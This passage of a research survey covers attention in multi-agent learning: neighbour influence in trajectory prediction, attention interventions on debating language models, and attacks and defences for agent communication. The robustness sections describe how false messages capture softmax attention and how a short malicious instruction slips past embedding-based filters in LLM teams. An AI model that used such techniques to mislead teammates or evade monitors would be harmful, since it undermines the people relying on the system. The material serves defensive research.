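| Trajectron++, pedestrians | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Trajectron++, driving | 0.49 | 0.49 |
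| PECNet, university campus | 9.29 | 9.28 |
| PECNet, basketball | 7.95 | 9.78 |
| Trajectron++, basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 |
| Trajectron++ with separate links, basketball | 4.78 | 7.49 |

PECNet uses attention to combine information about neighbours. On the campus data, its predictions were just as accurate without any neighbours, even though a map of its attention weights could have suggested that some of them mattered. The last row is Makansi and colleagues' own version of Trajectron++, which has a separate link for each neighbour instead of one for each type. It lost the most accuracy without neighbours, so it had learned to use them more.

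Makansi and colleagues point out that a Shapley value near zero does not prove that the neighbours had no influence on the real pedestrian, because the model may have failed to learn that influence. Their basketball results show that these designs can learn from other agents when doing so improves predictions. However, the average error can also stay the same because information about neighbours improves some predictions and worsens others, and later studies found that this happens often.

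### Irrelevant road users

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five labellers watch each 20-second scene from a self-driving car and mark every car, cyclist and pedestrian that affected its driving. They counted a road user as relevant if even one labeller marked it, because wrongly removing a relevant road user would spoil the test. On average, only 13 per cent of road users counted as relevant, and 24 per cent of those were marked by only one labeller.

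Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the irrelevant road users and measured how far the error moved in each scene, whether up or down:

$$\mathrm{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,\text{error after deletion}_i - \text{error before}_i\,\big| .$$

In most scenes, the error changed by at most 0.1 metres, but in some it changed by more than 1 metre, and occasionally by as much as 8 metres. Depending on the model, the average change was 0.07 to 0.23 metres, or 25 to 38 per cent of the original error.

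When Roelofs and colleagues removed irrelevant road users, the average error of a model called MultiPath++ rose by only 0.019 metres, from 0.376 to 0.395. Increases and decreases in individual scenes had partly cancelled out, and the average change per scene, ignoring direction, was 0.141 metres. The error fell in 43 per cent of scenes. It also fell in 43 per cent of scenes when they removed relevant road users instead, so a better prediction after a deletion does not prove that the deleted neighbour was irrelevant.

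The models distinguished relevant from irrelevant road users to some extent. Removing the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 metres on average across models, while removing the same number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.051 metres. Removing all the irrelevant ones, who are far more numerous, changed it by 0.131 metres. Many small influences can evidently add up to almost as much as a few important ones, as can the many small weights in soft attention.

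Some of the sensitivity may have a reasonable explanation. Roelofs and colleagues found that the model sometimes predicted illegal routes after the deletion, and suspect that it had been using other cars, instead of the map, to infer where the road was. A parked car can help the network in this way even if it is irrelevant to the driver. Scenes with very few road users may also have been rare in training, so part of the change may come from unfamiliar input, as when Inala and colleagues cut links without retraining.

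For a version of MultiPath++ trained to predict every road user, randomly leaving out parked and other stationary road users during training lowered the average error from 0.900 to 0.819 metres and the average change after deletion from 0.226 to 0.183. This resembles the random masks in REFIL, which also exposed the network to smaller groups than usual.

### Helpful and harmful neighbours

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, calculated a Shapley value for each neighbour in newer driving models. They call neighbours that improve a prediction "Super Agents" and those that make it worse "Confounding Agents". They then ran each model with all neighbours, with only the helpful ones, and with none.

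| Model | All neighbours | Only helpful ones | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| BeTop | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |
| MTR | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |

Jost and colleagues conclude that harmful neighbours nearly cancel the benefit of helpful ones. This fits QEANet, whose error falls by 0.063 with all neighbours and by 0.155 with only the helpful ones, but not MTR or EDA, which perform almost as well with all neighbours as with only the helpful ones.

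The error in the middle column is also optimistic, because choosing which neighbours help requires the true path, which is unknown when the prediction is made. Even if every neighbour pushed the prediction in a random direction, keeping only those that happened to push it the right way would lower the error. The gap between the first two columns therefore does not show that a better model could have recognised the harmful neighbours in advance.

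Another result suggests that chance plays a large part in which neighbours help a model. When Jost and colleagues ran the same trained QEANet with five random seeds, mostly the same neighbours helped each time. When they trained five copies from different seeds, the helpful neighbours differed between copies almost as much as if they had been picked at random. In MTR, the neighbours that human labellers had marked as relevant were only slightly more likely to help. A single attention map likewise describes only one training run, and a model from another run might rely on other neighbours.

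To make the models more selective, Jost and colleagues added a conditional information bottleneck. It compresses the neighbours' information $U$ into a representation $Z$, given the history $H$ of the road user whose path $Y$ the model predicts. Training minimises

$$\beta\, I(Z; U \mid H) - I(Z; Y \mid H),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term charges for everything kept, and the second rewards keeping what helps to predict the path. A larger $\beta$ makes the compression stricter. No one has to label relevant neighbours.

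The benefit depended on the model. The error fell from 0.673 to 0.664 for MTR and from 0.654 to 0.640 for EDA, measured on a wider set of scenes than in the table. The error rose from 0.948 to 0.985 for LAformer and from 0.988 to 1.018 for BeTop. QEANet improved slightly, but it improved by about as much when all neighbours were removed, so better selection of neighbours does not explain its improvement.

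The bottleneck also made MTR and EDA less sensitive to deletions, but not much more selective. Removing irrelevant road users changed MTR's error by 12.7 per cent without the bottleneck and 11.6 per cent with it. Removing relevant ones changed it by 61.7 and 58.1 per cent respectively, so the ratio of relevant to irrelevant effects rose only from 4.9 to 5.0. Jost and colleagues acknowledge that the bottleneck does not solve the main problem, because the models still cannot tell which neighbours are causally relevant.

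### From road users to teammates

The methods in these studies apply to cooperative teams better than the numerical results do. A mask can remove a teammate from an attention layer just as it removes a neighbour. Researchers can measure the change in each situation instead of the average change, compare real teammates with random ones, and repeat the test on several training runs.

The effects may be quite different in size for cooperative teams. Most pedestrians and drivers rarely have to respond to anyone, whereas a team's task may be impossible for one agent alone. Teammates that exchange messages also learn to make those messages useful. Basketball is the closest of these cases to a cooperative team, and neighbours mattered most in that case. A small change can also grow in a team, because one different action changes what everyone sees at the next step. Displacement error on a recorded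 path does not measure these effects.

### Blocking and steering attention between language models

Language models that work together do respond to one another's messages, and two studies from 2026 intervened on how they read them. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. For a reader whose earlier answer was X and whose peers answered Y, they measured

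$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X),$$

which rises as the reader moves towards its peers' answer. They then masked the disagreeing peers' messages in every attention layer, for all text that came after the messages.

Replacing the messages with neutral filler counts as removing 100 per cent of their influence. On that scale, masking the messages removed 132 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 117 per cent in Gemma-4-E4B. The figures exceed 100 because the masked models leaned further towards their own earlier answers than models given filler. In Qwen3.5-9B, masking removed only 80 per cent. Three quarters of that model's layers carry information forward in a running summary, which an attention mask cannot block. A visibility mask in such a network would therefore not guarantee that an agent learns nothing from a masked teammate.

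An intervention can prove that an agent relies heavily on a teammate, but not that this reliance is justified. Agents favoured a peer's text much more when the same text was labelled as their own earlier answer. Debating agents were also 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more likely to agree unanimously on a wrong answer than agents that reconsidered their answers alone.

Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance*, tried to direct the agents towards useful messages. Their system, AGENT-RADAR, requires no training. It splits the conversation into sentences and scores each one by

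$$\lambda_s^{\,d-1}\;\lambda_t^{\,a}\;\cos(s, q),$$

where $d$ is the number of links between the sender and the reader, $a$ is the age of the message in rounds, and the cosine measures how similar the sentence $s$ is in meaning to the current query $q$. Both $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_t$ lie between 0 and 1. If both were 0.8, a sentence from two links away and two rounds old would keep 0.8 × 0.64, or about half, of its similarity score. The program emphasises every sentence above a threshold and leaves the rest of the conversation in place.

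Zhang and colleagues tested it on three sets of questions that require combining several documents, one set of competition mathematics problems and one set of general reasoning questions. It improved all five scores in each of three existing multi-agent systems, by 1.6 to 12.9 points. The table shows some of the results for one of these systems, GPTSwarm, with a 4-billion-parameter model. MuSiQue is one of the multi-document sets.

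| Version | MuSiQue | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTSwarm alone | 26.9 | 81.8 | 64.2 |
| Selected sentences repeated in the prompt, no steering | 35.3 | 81.4 | 63.2 |
| Steering, distance ignored | 28.4 | 84.4 | 66.2 |
| Steering, distance and age ignored | 34.0 | 85.4 | 67.0 |
| Full AGENT-RADAR | 39.7 | 88.8 | 69.4 |

Steering helped more than repeating the selected sentences did, and the choice of sentences mattered. Steering also increased the time per task from about 969 to 1,197 seconds.

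These results are weaker evidence about attention weights than the name suggests, because AGENT-RADAR by default emphasises text by adjusting the model's output scores for the next word rather than its attention weights. Zhang and colleagues also tried PASTA, which does reweight selected attention heads, on an older Llama model. The MuSiQue score rose from 10.4 to 15.3, mathematics from 25.6 to 28.2 and general reasoning from 12.4 to 15.2. In that model at least, changing the attention weights improved the answers, so the original weights were not the best ones for using the conversation.

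### Tests on trained cooperative policies

Comparable tests on policies trained for a cooperative task are rare. One literature search found no study that changed the attention weights on individual teammates in such a policy and measured the effect on the attending agent's actions, though some may exist. Inala and colleagues came close by masking teammates in a trained transformer without retraining it, but they reported the whole team's performance, not the influence of any one teammate.

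The search found one close test of messages, in *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), where agents have to find paths without colliding. Each message combines the agent's evolving intent with a second vector. Without retraining, removing the second vector did little harm, but removing the intent hurt performance sharply as teams grew. The test shows which part of a message the team needs, but not which teammate's message it needs.

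Other studies changed what an agent receives without involving attention weights. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) proposed measuring how an agent's action probabilities change when an experimenter substitutes a different message. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) made such a substitution in a specially designed task. The probability of the receiver's action changed by 0.998 on average, so the receiver depended almost completely on the message. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), each agent estimates facts such as its teammates' positions and then acts on these estimates. Overwriting an estimate shows whether the agent uses it to coordinate.

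Shapley values are more common in this field, according to Poupart and colleagues, but they called interpretability work on multi-agent deep reinforcement learning "anecdotal" in 2025. Researchers mostly use Shapley values to divide credit for the team's success among its members. A teammate's high contribution does not show that attention to that teammate was well placed. For example, a goalkeeper may contribute a great deal to a win even if the striker never uses the goalkeeper's information.

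Comparing attention weights with how much an agent's action probabilities change when each teammate is masked would take little computation. For an agent with nine teammates, masking each in turn takes nine extra runs of the network per decision, and exact Shapley values take 512. Replacing a teammate's value vector with one from another episode would help separate the effect of losing information from the effect of redistributing the attention weights. Because most of these teams run in simulators, the experimenter could also continue the same situation with and without the change and compare the rewards, which is impossible with recorded traffic.

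## Tests with false messages, noise and larger teams

A trained team may face conditions that did not occur in training, such as false messages from a teammate, a failed sensor, or growth from five agents to a thousand. The learned attention matrices are fixed after training, so the attention weights can adjust only in ways the network has already learned.

### How a false message attracts weight

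In TarMAC, the sender attaches the key to its own message, so a dishonest sender can choose the key as well as the content. Suppose the messages from three honest teammates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a fourth sender picks a key that scores 5. The exponential of 5 is 148.4, while the other three exponentials add up to 11.1. The false message therefore gets a weight of 0.93, and the three honest ones share 0.07. An equal average of the four messages would give the false one a weight of 0.25, whatever its key.

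The sender does not have to know the reader's query exactly to attract its attention. Doubling the length of a key doubles its score, so a long enough key outscores the others if its dot product with the query is positive. If the dot product is negative, extra length lowers the weight, so an attacker still has to learn what its readers usually look for. Computing the key at the receiving end does not remove the weakness, since the sender still chooses the message. *SSA* (2025) describes the same behaviour in language models, where softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, relevant or not, once its score is far enough above the rest. The paper proposes a different scoring function.

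Averaging is not safe either, because a sender can also choose a very large value. But if the network limits every entry of a value to between −1 and 1, one false message in an average of four can shift an entry by at most 0.5, compared with nearly 2 under attention. The separate sigmoid weights that Vijay and colleagues tried also limit the damage, because a false message can get a weight of at most 1 and takes no weight from the true ones.

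### Learned attacks on three systems

In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against CommNet, TarMAC and NDQ (a method that keeps messages short). They trained each team normally, then picked one agent at random and trained a second network to alter its messages. The training rewarded this network for lowering the team's reward and penalised it for changing the messages too much. The agent kept acting as before, so its actions did not reveal the attack.

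In a game where three CommNet agents hunt prey, the attacker cut the team's return by 40 per cent, and by 33 per cent in a version that penalises failed catches. Its random changes early in training had no obvious effect, so the damage came from what it learned. The attacker also sharply reduced NDQ's win rate on two StarCraft maps. The table shows TarMAC's success rates at the traffic junction, in per cent.

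| Condition | Easy junction | Hard junction |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.9 | 94.9 |
| One false sender | 87.2 | 88.8 |
| One false sender, with filter | 96.4 | 93.2 |

TarMAC's performance fell less than CommNet's, but the tasks and measures differ, so this does not show that attention protects a team. The success rates also do not show whether the attacker drew more attention weight to its messages or only changed their content. Recording the attention weights during the attack would show which happened.

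The filter in the last row has two parts. A detector estimates how likely each message is to be false, and a second network tries to restore the messages that the detector flags. Xue and colleagues trained the detector with labels that identified the altered messages, and trained the second network to reproduce the original messages. The filter recovered almost three quarters of the loss at each junction, although the uncertainty at the hard junction, about 8 points, is larger than the loss. With the filter, NDQ's win rates reached about 60 and 55 per cent.

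The protection weakened when the attacker was retrained against the finished filter. The attacker then lowered CommNet's return by about 30 per cent in one version of the hunt and 20 per cent in the other. Xue and colleagues therefore developed R-MACRL, which builds a collection of attackers and filters, training each new one against a mixture of its current opponents. Across six tasks, this defence earned 2 to 11 per cent more than a single filter.

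### Votes over subsets of messages

In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) present AME, a defence that, unlike a filter, doesn't have to recognise false messages. They believe it is the first certified defence for communicating agents. During training, an agent acts on its own observations and $k$ randomly chosen messages. After training, the agent runs its policy on every subset of $k$ messages and takes the action chosen most often, or the median if actions are continuous, such as a speed.

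For $n$ messages, of which at most $C$ are false, the guarantee for continuous actions requires

$$\binom{n-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k},$$

which means that more than half of the subsets contain only honest messages. With eight messages, two of them false, there are 28 pairs, and 15 are entirely honest. The other 13 cannot move the median outside the range of actions that honest pairs suggest. With subsets of three, only 20 of 56 are honest and the guarantee fails. If half or more of the messages are false, no subset size works.

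For discrete actions, the winning action needs more votes than there are subsets containing a false message, which is 13 here. If the attackers steer all 13 towards a bad action, 14 of the 15 honest pairs have to agree on a good one. Sun and colleagues point out that real attackers rarely steer every such subset, so the defence often works even when the vote condition is not met.

Tests of AME used nine agents searching for food and ten agents managing stocks of goods. With one or two false messages per step, the attacked agent earned about as much as it did without an attack. With three, which is more than the guarantee covers, it still did better than undefended agents, which sometimes did worse than agents that never communicated. Training against simulated attackers did not help.

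AME relies on honest messages containing overlapping information. In a task like Iqbal and Sha's Rover-Tower, where only one teammate has the necessary information, just 7 of the 28 pairs would include that teammate, and the other 21 could outvote them. The guarantee would still hold, because it only requires an action that some honest pair would suggest, even if that pair lacks the necessary information. Voting therefore works worst in tasks where an agent has to pick out one particular teammate.

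Another defence ties attention more directly to trust. In earlier work described by Xue and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues generated the attention weights with a probabilistic model instead of learning them in the usual way. They tested this defence against random attacks, so it is unclear how well it would work against a learned attack.

A team that relies on a few links is also vulnerable when those links fail. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, counted messages in T2MAC, a system that learns when to communicate, and found that 30 per cent of the links carried nearly 70 per cent of the traffic. Their method, DMAC, trains an adversary that chooses which links to mask at every step. The adversary gets a higher reward when the team does badly and when it masks few links. The team then trains again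 under these masks, which forces it to use other links.

Depending on the task, DMAC improved T2MAC's robustness to a learned attack by 48 to 82 per cent compared with two other defences. It also performed best without an attack. These tests removed messages instead of falsifying them, so they show that the team had learned to use spare links but not whether it could recognise a false message.

*Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) found that attacks do more damage when the attacker selects which messages to alter, even against more robust communication methods. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) criticises many defences for adding communication stages, which increase the overhead of training and use. It proposes replacing the learned vectors with symbolic messages that are harder to corrupt and that people can read.

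### Noisy observations and unreliable teammates

Unlike an attack, noise is not chosen to do the most harm. In *Distributed Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Coordination against Noise*, Motokawa and Sugawara (2022) tested DA3-X, a predecessor of the DA6-X system whose attention maps they later studied. Six agents collect objects in three connected rooms. Each agent sees a small square of cells around it, and noise randomly adds agents, objects and walls to this view or removes them.

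The table shows the average number of objects collected per episode. DQN and IQN are two standard learning algorithms, each tested with and without DA3-X. In the second row, the agents see a larger square whose outermost ring is random. In the third, each entry in the outermost ring has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. In the last, the error rate is 20, 10 or 5 per cent, depending on the distance from the agent.

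| Noise | DQN | DQN with DA3-X | IQN | IQN with DA3-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 209.8 | 232.1 | 235.1 | 239.9 |
| Random extra ring | 208.0 | 230.4 | 234.8 | 240.2 |
| Some errors in outer ring | 156.9 | 185.2 | 176.5 | 178.9 |
| Errors throughout | 41.9 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 75.6 |

Under the heaviest noise, DQN agents with DA3-X collected almost twice as many objects as those without it and collided with each other 7.2 times per episode, compared with 18.2. However, DA3-X adds a transformer, so the gain may come partly from the larger network.

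The random ring shows how easy it is to misread an attention map. DA3-X's attention weights on the ring were almost all 0.000, and Motokawa and Sugawara take this as the reason the noise did no harm. But the agents without attention lost almost nothing either. The noise is always in the same place, and an ordinary network can learn to ignore inputs that are always useless.

In a second experiment, two of the six agents wandered without collecting anything. In one example, an agent gave an attention weight of 0.125 to a working teammate that stood near the closer of two objects, and went to the other object. When a wanderer approached the closer object instead, the agent gave the wanderer a weight of 0.028 and took the closer object.

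In this case the weights match sensible behaviour, but the agents could identify every teammate, and the same two were wanderers throughout training. The network could therefore learn to ignore those two identities. If another teammate broke down after training, its identity would not change, so the network might not ignore it. The noise tests have the same limitation, because the agents trained under the same kind of noise used in the tests.

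### Short-range links

Attention can also lose information when teammates are out of range. Shaik and colleagues tested their system, DG-MAPPO, with agents that could pass vectors only over short distances. They reduced the range from 9 units to 4 on two SMAC maps and trained new teams. The table shows win rates in per cent.

| Range and rounds of messages | 6h vs 8z | MMM2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 units | 95.0 | 98.9 |
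| 4 units, one round | 77.1 | 90.6 |
| 4 units, half as many rounds as agents | 83.7 | 92.7 |
| 4 units, as many rounds as agents | 83.8 | 93.1 |

Results with the short range were 5.8 points lower on MMM2 and 11.2 points lower on 6h vs 8z, even with the most rounds and more training. On MMM2, using ten rounds instead of one sent ten times as many vectors and improved the result by 2.5 points, which is less than the spread between runs.

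Even at the short range, an agent had links to about half of its team on average, so the communication graph was not very sparse. The method also assumes that a chain of links connects any two agents. If a group of soldiers moves out of range of the rest, information from the others cannot reach it, whatever the attention weights or the number of communication rounds.

DG-MAPPO also has a training loss that rewards neighbours for ending up with similar vectors. On 6h vs 8z, this loss helped a lot with six rounds and only a little with one. Similar vectors suit a team whose members all need the same overview, but they might be a disadvantage in Rover-Tower, where each rover needs information from a different tower.

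### How softmax spreads out in larger teams

Attention has a further problem with team size, even if every message is honest and exact. Suppose an agent may read $n$ teammates, one of them is relevant, and its score exceeds the others' equal scores by $\Delta$. Its weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}.$$

With a lead of 4, the numerator is 54.6 whatever the team size, and the denominator grows by 1 with each added irrelevant teammate. Solving for the lead gives $\Delta = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, so the lead must increase by about 0.69 to keep $\alpha$ the same when the number of irrelevant teammates doubles.

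| Readable teammates | Weight with a lead of 4 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.93 | 3.6 |
| 65 | 0.46 | 6.4 |
| 1,025 | 0.05 | 9.1 |

Training with five teammates is unlikely to teach a network a score lead of 9, because a lead of 4 already gives the right teammate nearly all the attention weight. In the larger team, even if all the irrelevant teammates send zeros, that teammate's message reaches the following layers at about a twentieth of its size in training.

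Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved the general result. If all scores lie between $m$ and $M$, no numerator exceeds $e^{M}$ and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^{m}$, so

$$\alpha \le \frac{1}{n}\, e^{M-m} .$$

If the spread of attention scores is bounded, every attention weight shrinks towards 0 as the number of scores $n$ grows. The spread is provably bounded in a transformer whose input tokens come from a finite set, and the proof extends to agents whose observations stay within fixed bounds.

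The proof does not establish how large a team must be before this matters, which depends on the spread. In the language model Gemma 2B, the average spread within a head was 5.69, so one item among 1,025 could get a weight of at most 0.22. At the largest spread, 14.78, a single item could still get almost all the weight.

To measure the effect, Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, then tested it on larger sets without further training. The last column gives results with adaptive temperature, a remedy that divides the scores by a number below 1 when the weights are too spread out.

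| Items in the set | Accuracy with softmax (%) | With adaptive temperature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| 64 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 256 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| 1,024 | 53.8 | 57.7 |
| 16,384 | 12.4 | 14.0 |

The remedy recovers little because it changes only the weights, and the scores can also be wrong. In a large set, a wrong item is more likely to get the highest score by chance, and sharpening then gives that item more weight. Switching a trained network to hard attention on the top score would have the same problem. Gemma 2B did better on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks when Veličković and colleagues also fine-tuned it with adaptive temperature.

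Other researchers have used a simpler correction that multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the number of items. If the factor is 1 for five teammates, it is about 2.6 for 65, so a lead of 4 becomes 10.4 and the relevant teammate gets a weight of more than 0.99. But the factor depends only on the number of teammates, so it also sharpens the weights when an agent should combine information from many of them.

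Veličković and colleagues list several remedies, including attention without normalisation, such as separate sigmoid weights. This keeps a relevant message at full size, but irrelevant messages still contribute. If the relevant teammate scores 2 and the others each score −2, the relevant one gets a weight of 0.88 and the others get 0.12 each. With 1,024 irrelevant teammates, the irrelevant weights add up to 122, so the relevant teammate has less than 1 per cent of the total, compared with 5 per cent under softmax.

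Masks solve the problem more directly by keeping $n$ small. In COMPASS, the 4-metre limit means that each robot attends to about twelve others at the starting density, whether the flock has 64 robots or 1,024. A lead of 4 would still give a weight of about 0.82. The mask helps only if the relevant robots are within that 4-metre range.

A good result in a large team does not by itself show that attention keeps working as a team grows. With Iqbal and Sha's critic, reward per episode stayed steady as they added pairs to Rover-Tower, but they trained the critic separately for each team size, so it could learn to give relevant teammates a larger score lead in larger teams. To test for this, researchers would train a team at one size, run it at several larger ones, and record how much attention weight the relevant teammate gets.

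### Trust scores from attention patterns

In teams of language models, a high attention weight can be a sign that something is wrong with a message. For *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) collected more than 20,000 messages. Some were sound, and each of the others had one fault: it was false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. They then measured the attention from the last input token to the tokens of each message. In the example they plot for Llama-3.1-8B, the faulty messages received more attention than the sound one. He and colleagues suggest that the model may be dealing with uncertainty, conflicts or errors.

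However, the measure depends partly on message length. If one message has twice as many tokens as another but gets the same total weight, its average weight per token is half as large. Faulty messages could therefore seem to attract more attention if they are shorter.

Different faults also activated different heads, with head 2 standing out for irrelevant messages and head 27 for badly written ones. The method, A-Trust, averages each head's attention over all layers, which gives 32 numbers per message for this model. Six simple classifiers use these numbers to estimate the probability of each fault. They separated faulty messages from sound ones more clearly than GPT-4o's ratings did.

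He and colleagues trained and tested the classifiers on the same collection of messages, which made the task easier than it would be in real use. The false and biased messages came from existing datasets, and GPT-4o wrote the other four kinds, so a classifier could partly recognise where a text came from instead of what was wrong with it.

The program rejects a message if any of the six scores exceeds its threshold. If each classifier wrongly rejected 5 per cent of sound messages, and their errors were independent, the program would reject about 26 per cent of sound messages. He and colleagues nevertheless report that the full system made teams significantly more robust against malicious messages.

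A-Trust uses attention as evidence for a separate classifier, which is safer than treating the attention weights themselves as a measure of trust. An alternative is to compare messages by their embeddings, vectors that represent their meaning, and remove the unusual ones. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) shows that an attacker can evade this filter by adding a short malicious instruction to an ordinary message, which hardly changes its embedding. The paper proposes using the model's confidence to decide which messages to remove or give less influence. Both embeddings and confidence became less useful for detecting attacks over successive rounds, and they did so faster when the agents had more links, so a filter has to act early.

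### Private content in shared caches

A teammate's internal state can reveal more than its messages do. Some teams of language models exchange their caches of keys and values directly, which saves writing and rereading text. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct an agent's private input from such a cache. Low attention weights don't protect this input, because the decoder uses the stored keys and values regardless of how much attention the receiving agent gives them.

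LCGuard transforms the cache before an agent sends it. Training alternates between improving the decoder and improving the transformation, which minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} - \beta\, L_{\text{rec}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the team's error on its task and $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the decoder's error in reconstructing the private input. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to privacy. The table shows results for four agents in a chain, each running Qwen3-4B, on a privacy test called PrivacyLens.

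| Protection | Attack success | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.871 | 0.780 |
| Privacy rules for the agents' behaviour | 0.845 | 0.612 |
| Random noise | 0.332 | 0.285 |
| LCGuard, one link at a time | 0.259 | 0.650 |
| LCGuard, all links together | 0.216 | 0.710 |

Privacy rules barely reduced the attack's success, because an agent's cache can still contain a secret that the agent leaves out of its text. Noise removed useful content along with private content. Training the transformation for all links together worked better than training it for one link at a time, because an adversary can combine fragments from several caches.

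Some of the paper's other results need explaining. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each of the five methods has the same attack success and helpfulness on PrivacyLens as on a different test, AgentLeak, to three decimal places. Separate measurements would almost never agree so closely. An additional test, labelled with the same model and task as the table above, gives attack success rates of 0.285 for a weak decoder and 0.365 for a strong one, both higher than the 0.216 in the main results.

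LCGuard makes reconstruction harder for the decoders that Asif and colleagues tried, but the rise with a stronger decoder shows that it does not guarantee protection against better ones. A visibility mask that withholds the whole cache would guarantee that protection on the link it blocks, but the receiving agent would also lose everything useful in the cache.
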